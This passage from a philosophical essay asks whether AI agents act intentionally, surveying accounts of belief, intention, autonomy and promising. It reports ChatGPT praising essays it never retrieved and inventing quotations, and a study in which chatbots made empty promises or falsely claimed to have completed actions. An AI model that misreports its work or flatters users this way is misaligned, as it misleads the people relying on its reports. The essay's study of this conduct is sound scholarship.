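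Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another, created by a different prompt, wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the differences. The first reply becomes empty if every change of wording creates a new agent, because then no agent could ever be unstable. Researchers can test the second, because pleasing the woman would require the same response to both versions of her request.

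Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that a model's confinement to text is a serious obstacle. A human who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point out that coding agents break a large task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails, which we naturally describe in terms of intentions. But they note that users set these agents' goals and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive. An employee also takes goals from other people, and someone with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea. It matters more that a model's training, its developer's instructions and its user's request may conflict, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open.

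### Finding an intention by fixing the outcome

Even if an AI agent makes choices, we need a way to find out what a particular choice was for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, a gardener who waters her plants intends them to grow if she would no longer want to water them once she knew they would grow anyway.

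Suppose that a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A delivers the parcel with a probability of 0.9 and wakes a neighbour. Route B delivers it with a probability of 0.5 and wakes nobody. The robot gives delivery a value of 10 and nothing else any value, so the expected values are:

- Route A: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Route B: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Route B, if it delivered the parcel as often as route A: 0.9 × 10 = 9
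- Route B, if it also woke the neighbour: 0.5 × 10 = 5

The robot takes route A, which delivers the parcel more often than route B but wakes the neighbour. The robot would no longer prefer A if B delivered the parcel as often, but it would still prefer A if the only change were that B woke the neighbour too. The robot therefore intends to deliver the parcel but not to wake the neighbour, even if it knows that it will.

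To put the central condition in general terms, let π be the way of acting that the agent chose, π′ an alternative that it could have chosen, Y a set of outcomes and U what the agent values. The agent intended Y only if, for some π′:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

E means the expected value. Ward and colleagues add that no smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition. In their example, a woman gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, but she wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She intends all three together. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but the condition holds without this outcome, so she doesn't intend it.

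They treat circumstances in the same way, so if A and B are the only options, the robot doesn't intentionally cause the delivery on days when route B would have delivered the parcel too. This is odd, because a commuter who takes the fast train still gets to work intentionally, even if the slow train would have been in time. We can fix the robot's case by adding the option of leaving the parcel at the depot, but then what an agent intends depends partly on which alternatives we include.

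Researchers often don't know what an AI agent values, so Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent then does something else. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when doing so is strictly better. The test resembles the lever-pressing experiments with rats, except that those made the outcome worthless instead of guaranteeing it.

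The behavioural version works well for CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. Researchers trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it carried on to the right, so it hadn't been going there for the coin. A system trained with coins in different places did change its route.

Language models are harder to test because guaranteeing an outcome in a conversation usually means telling the model something, which can affect its answer in other ways. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an early model by today's standards, that the user might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. It told the user to call for medical help. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin, and they concluded that it had intended an ambulance to be on the way.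 They also asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive, which it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. The extra sentence probably changed what the request seemed to be about, though a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

An ordinary thermostat would also pass the behavioural test, since it doesn't turn on the heating in a room that is certain to stay warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems and say it is more appropriate the more rationally a system behaves. The definition applies to a single decision, so it doesn't cover the kind of commitment Bratman describes, which can last from Wednesday to Friday. It also assumes that there was a decision. We have to know whether Davidson's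 nervous climber let go of the rope on purpose before we ask what he intended by letting go.

### Sampling without commitment

Keshet could accept that treating an AI agent as if it had beliefs and goals may help us predict it, and still deny that the agent chooses anything. On this view, successful prediction doesn't show that those states mean anything to the agent. Functionalists think a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays, so they would say that an agent has intentions if its internal states play the right roles. Keshet answers that playing those roles wouldn't by itself make the states meaningful to the agent or make its outputs commitments of its own.

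Keshet takes the same view of models that reason in writing. Such a model may generate several solutions to a problem and select the most common one, but it doesn't weigh them as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects. It may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding.

Part of this argument relies on an outdated picture of training. According to Keshet, models learn to predict human text and don't use sampling during training. That is true of the first stage, but not of later training on scored samples, which is the kind of learning that Butlin thinks can produce an agent. Chance in sampling doesn't rule out intention either. On Schurger's model, chance determines exactly when people press a button, but they still press it intentionally. Random sampling might similarly determine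 how an AI agent phrases a letter it already has the goal of sending.

List's reply can also be made to Keshet's claim about reasons. People respond to reasons by means of neurons that merely fire, so the fact that a model works by statistics doesn't show that it can't respond to reasons. If an agent stops sending the letter when it learns that the woman has changed her mind, and would also have stopped if the address had turned out to be wrong, it is adjusting to facts that count against sending it. It remains disputed whether those facts are reasons *for the agent*. If, as Keshet holds, a system could behave in all these ways while its states meant nothing to it, no behaviour could settle the dispute.

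### Systems that nothing matters to

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give more specific conditions for being an agent and argue that a language model is not an autonomous one. Barandiaran also co-wrote the account of minimal agency that includes the bacterium swimming towards sugar. In their view, a language model, unlike a bacterium, isn't the product of its own activity or even directly affected by it. It also doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it only partly meets a third condition, which is to be the origin and lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings.

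Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks, which can take part in tasks that have a purpose without having any purpose of its own. This fits the woman's evening quite well. She wants to leave, her request gives the task its purpose, and the agent supplies the steps. Barandiaran and Almendros also think that people and models can combine closely enough to create a new form of human agency, in which the technology is closer to the production of intentions than any earlier tool. If the woman had only vaguely wanted a change, and the agent's suggestions had helped turn this into a plan to resign, the plan would be hers, but she wouldn't have formed it alone.

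A defender of AI agency can question each condition. A hospital patient kept alive by machines can still intentionally change a will. A person who answers the telephone acts, although the caller started the conversation. The condition about norms is harder to dispute, because people who take on someone else's goal normally do so because of goals of their own. But it is a condition on autonomous agency, and a secretary who types a letter does so intentionally even if typing it was entirely the manager's idea.

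Chai and Railton take a position between the two sides. They treat agency as a matter of degree, but say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and merely simulate traits such as supportiveness. They don't think this stops AI systems from being agents that the law could regulate, because corporations are similar agents. A company can pursue a goal for longer than any of its staff live, break a rule and pay a fine, without having a mind of its own.

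The comparison with companies shows that we can treat something as an agent for legal purposes without settling whether it has experiences. It is less helpful for deciding whether an AI agent's outputs are intentional performances. When a company cancels a contract, people within it have considered the matter and somebody has signed the letter on purpose, but nobody fills those roles in an AI agent.

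### Promises and assertions

Speaking is one of Schutz's examples of working, and AI agents affect people largely through words. Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not the chatbot has intentions. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays, assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she hadn't written, but it hadn't retrieved the essays. We can call its assurance false only because the sentence means what it would mean if a person had said it.

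Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself meant anything by the sentence or asserted it. The sentence could therefore be false without being a lie, because lying normally requires an intention to deceive.

A person can make a promise without intending to keep it. A man who says "I'll pay you back on Friday" with no intention of paying has still promised, and he owes the money. So the lack of an intention to follow through would not by itself stop a chatbot from promising. A more serious difficulty is that a promise must be made by someone who can owe something.

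Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, avoid this difficulty by asking only whether a chatbot's promise could come true. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't send a reminder tomorrow, so "I'll remind you tomorrow" is an empty commitment as soon as it appears. They also looked for false reports that an action was complete, and for promises that the system could have kept but did nothing to arrange, such as a reminder it never entered in its scheduling tool. Their test set contained 293 requests, and all the tools were simulated.

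When Tang and colleagues gave four fairly small models no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of the responses failed in one of these ways. Most failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of responses the model claimed to have done something it hadn't. The software that labelled the responses marked too many as failures, and after correcting for this, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, usually explained what it couldn't do. It failed in 4.4% of its responses and never falsely claimed to have acted, though it also judged its own answers.

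Telling the small models when they would run cut their failures to 25.0%, which suggests that some of the empty promises came from missing information. A model without information about its own situation is a little like Don Quixote, whose project was practicable as far as he knew. But once the models had a scheduling tool, the same information made no difference to the failure rate. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the models didn't make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. In those cases, the model had output the words of a promise without taking the only available step towards keeping it.

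None of this shows whether a model intends to keep its promises, and Tang and colleagues didn't set out to test that. An agent that makes the promise and schedules the reminder has at least connected what it says with what will happen. The tool call is better evidence of a goal than the promise, since a model can produce the words just because people usually say them in reply to requests like these.

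It also matters whom an agent's words commit. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent makes no commitment of its own when it writes text on a user's behalf. The letter the agent sends on Friday therefore commits the woman to leaving, even if the agent chose every word of it. In another condition of the experiment, the models acted as customer support for a fictional utility company. If such an agent tells a customer that a colleague will call back, any obligation to call surely falls on the company. This fits Keshet's view that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that deploy these systems.

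### What divides the two sides

Both sides can largely agree about what AI agents do, but they disagree about whether an intentional performance requires more than internal states that play the right functional role. List doesn't require more, and neither do Ward and colleagues. Dung's dimensions don't presuppose consciousness, though he leaves open whether some forms of agency need it. Butlin does require more, since his copy of DQN behaves exactly like the original and lacks only its history.

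Requiring a body seems the least promising addition. Engineers have already connected language models to robots, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention a robot of this kind that can fetch a bag of crisps from a counter. If an AI agent isn't acting when it sends an email, it is hard to see how giving it an arm would make it able to act. Barandiaran and Almendros could agree, because an arm doesn't give the system anything of its own to maintain.

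A more plausible requirement is that an agent must have a stake in the outcome. But a temporary clerk who posts the woman's letter at her request does so intentionally, even if he doesn't know her or care whether she resigns. A defender of the requirement can reply that the clerk has goals only because some things matter to him, such as his wages. This may be true of every creature we know, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could have goals. Having a stake also isn't enough for having intentions, since a bacterium has a stake in what happens to it but has no intentions.

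Experience is the hardest requirement to dismiss. Schutz defined conduct as experience that has meaning for the person who has it. If AI agents have no experiences, strictly speaking none of their outputs is even conduct, so the tool call can't count as working in his sense. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have conscious experiences, though they add that very little is known about this. Someone who believes that functional role is enough would have to drop experience from Schutz's definition, leaving working defined as carrying out a project in the outer world because one intends to.

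We can't tell from familiar cases which part of the definition matters. Suppose a man gets up in his sleep, types a coherent letter of resignation and sends it. Most people would hesitate to say that he resigned intentionally. One explanation is that he wasn't conscious of what he was doing. Another is that his typing was unconnected to his other plans, so he would have continued even if his dream had contradicted everything he wanted when awake. In sleepwalkers these failings tend to occur together. An AI agent might have only the first. It might have no experiences, but still check the letter against its user's other plans, stop if the user objects and be able to explain why it was sending the letter.
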